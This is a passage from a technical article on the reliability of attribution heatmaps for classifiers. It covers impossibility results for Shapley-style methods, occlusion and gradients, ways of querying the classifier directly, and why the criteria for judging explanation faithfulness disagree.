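| Behaviour near 0.5 | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 |
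|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rising | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Completeness requires the pixel's relevance to equal f(0.5) − f(0.2), which is 0 for all three functions. A relevance of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the score doesn't depend on the pixel.

The general construction is the same. For a sum of functions of one feature each, the two properties imply φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]. Changing the slope of f_j outside the range changes the average but not the behaviour inside the range, so a suitable slope can give feature j any relevance. So there is always a classifier with behaviour A and another with behaviour B that have the same heatmap. If a user who sees that heatmap answers A with probability p, Spec is at most p and Sens is at most 1 − p.

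Shapley values satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from them. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the classifiers in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple family of one-feature models, a·xⁿ − x with a chosen at random from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the replacement values, the sign of the relevance did not match the direction of the score at least a quarter of the time.

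They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. For both tasks, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. The test was severe for images because each question concerned a single pixel changing by at most a tenth of its range. The Shapley program hid groups of pixels to save time, so it was poorly suited to questions about individual ones. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a heatmap can identify a whole head or watermark.

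### Which methods escape?

Many perturbation methods, including occlusion, are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the two-pixel example, occlusion's relevances add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, although the score differs by 1 in both cases. The theorem also doesn't cover RISE or the mask searches of Fong and Vedaldi, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out mathematically when these methods are reliable.

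Occlusion is outside the proof's scope mostly on a technicality. When the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, covering one pixel lowers the score by f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)], the same quantity as before, so occlusion fails on the classifiers in the proof too. In the table above, all three classifiers score 0.5 both with the pixel in place and with it replaced, so a method that tests only those two pixel values cannot distinguish them, however it combines the results. Soft-edged masks, such as those in RISE, also produce values in between and could reveal a difference.

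Gradients are exempt for a better reason. They measure how the score responds to tiny changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether the score is sensitive to a feature within a small enough range. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes, including removing a pixel.

The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends largely on whether the method measured what the user wants to know. Occlusion correctly shows that replacing the pixel with dark grey leaves the score unchanged, but a user would be wrong to conclude from this that brightening it slightly would also have no effect.

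### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the classifier on the relevant inputs. To find out whether the score responds to a feature, one can try random values within the range and see whether the score ever changes. If the score cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and it changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, then n tries detect this with probability

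1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries detect the dependence about 92% of the time. When ten pixels can all vary together, similar certainty takes roughly 20,000 tries, and the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Searching every possible change to a 64 by 64 patch is therefore infeasible.

But many practical questions concern one particular change, so answering them takes much less computation. In the two-pixel example, scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) is enough to tell the four classifiers apart. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this kind of change when they edited the copyright tag.

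The method starts from a particular contrast of this kind, such as the same object on two different backgrounds. It reveals both pictures gradually and records the difference between their scores at each stage. If the complete pictures receive clearly different scores, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence, and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the complete pictures receive nearly the same score, any earlier difference counts as fragility. The three amounts add up to the total size of the response, which is all an ordinary magnitude-based method would report.

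An audit of 72 models on ImageNet-9 compared cases where the total response was nearly the same but the models behaved differently in separate tests. The largest of the three amounts matched the observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the total alone. The total was bound to do badly because the comparison deliberately removed differences in it, but the result still shows that responses of equal size can mean quite different things. Changing only how the pictures were revealed increased the total by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but hardly changed the evidence.

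This approach needs someone to choose the contrast. The three labels also describe the response without identifying its cause. High fragility could come from strange-looking partial pictures or from an uncertain classifier.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

If several methods give different heatmaps, it would help to have a test that picks out the most faithful one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

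- **Infidelity** is the average squared error when someone uses the relevances to predict how much the score will fall. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the score when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall when those features are removed. Higher is better.

Their example has four features and a full score of 20. Infidelity tests the removal of one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use the two features with the highest relevance.

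| Relevances | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion, even though the classifier, input and replacement values are the same throughout and there is no measurement error.

Even under one criterion, the ranking of explanation methods can reverse when the perturbations change. For the OR classifier, occlusion gives (0, 0) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). If infidelity is measured by removing one pixel at a time, the error is 0 for occlusion and 0.25 for Shapley values. If it is measured by removing both pixels together, the error is 1 for occlusion and 0 for Shapley values.

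Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria, which differ in the altered inputs they compare, the response they count in the explanation's favour and the way they combine the results. They argue that the underlying difficulty is that a heatmap has no definite meaning by itself. A bright region could mean that the region is sufficient for the decision, that it is necessary for the decision, or that removing it would lower the score by a certain amount. A heatmap's accuracy can be judged only after someone has settled which of these it is supposed to mean.

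They illustrate the choice with letters explaining why a bank refused someone credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a letter limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

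This is the AND classifier again, and the effect of changing one factor at a time seems more useful to the applicant. But if either factor alone were enough to trigger the penalty, as in OR, changing just one would not remove it, and a letter based on individual changes would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to guide the choice of criterion, but acknowledge that the purpose doesn't determine every detail in the credit case.

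Their analysis covers only criteria that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, not tests that retrain the classifier. Within that scope, the diagnosis fits image classifiers well. For the OR classifier, the watermark is sufficient but not necessary, so a heatmap that marks it is right if "relevant" means sufficient but wrong if it means necessary.
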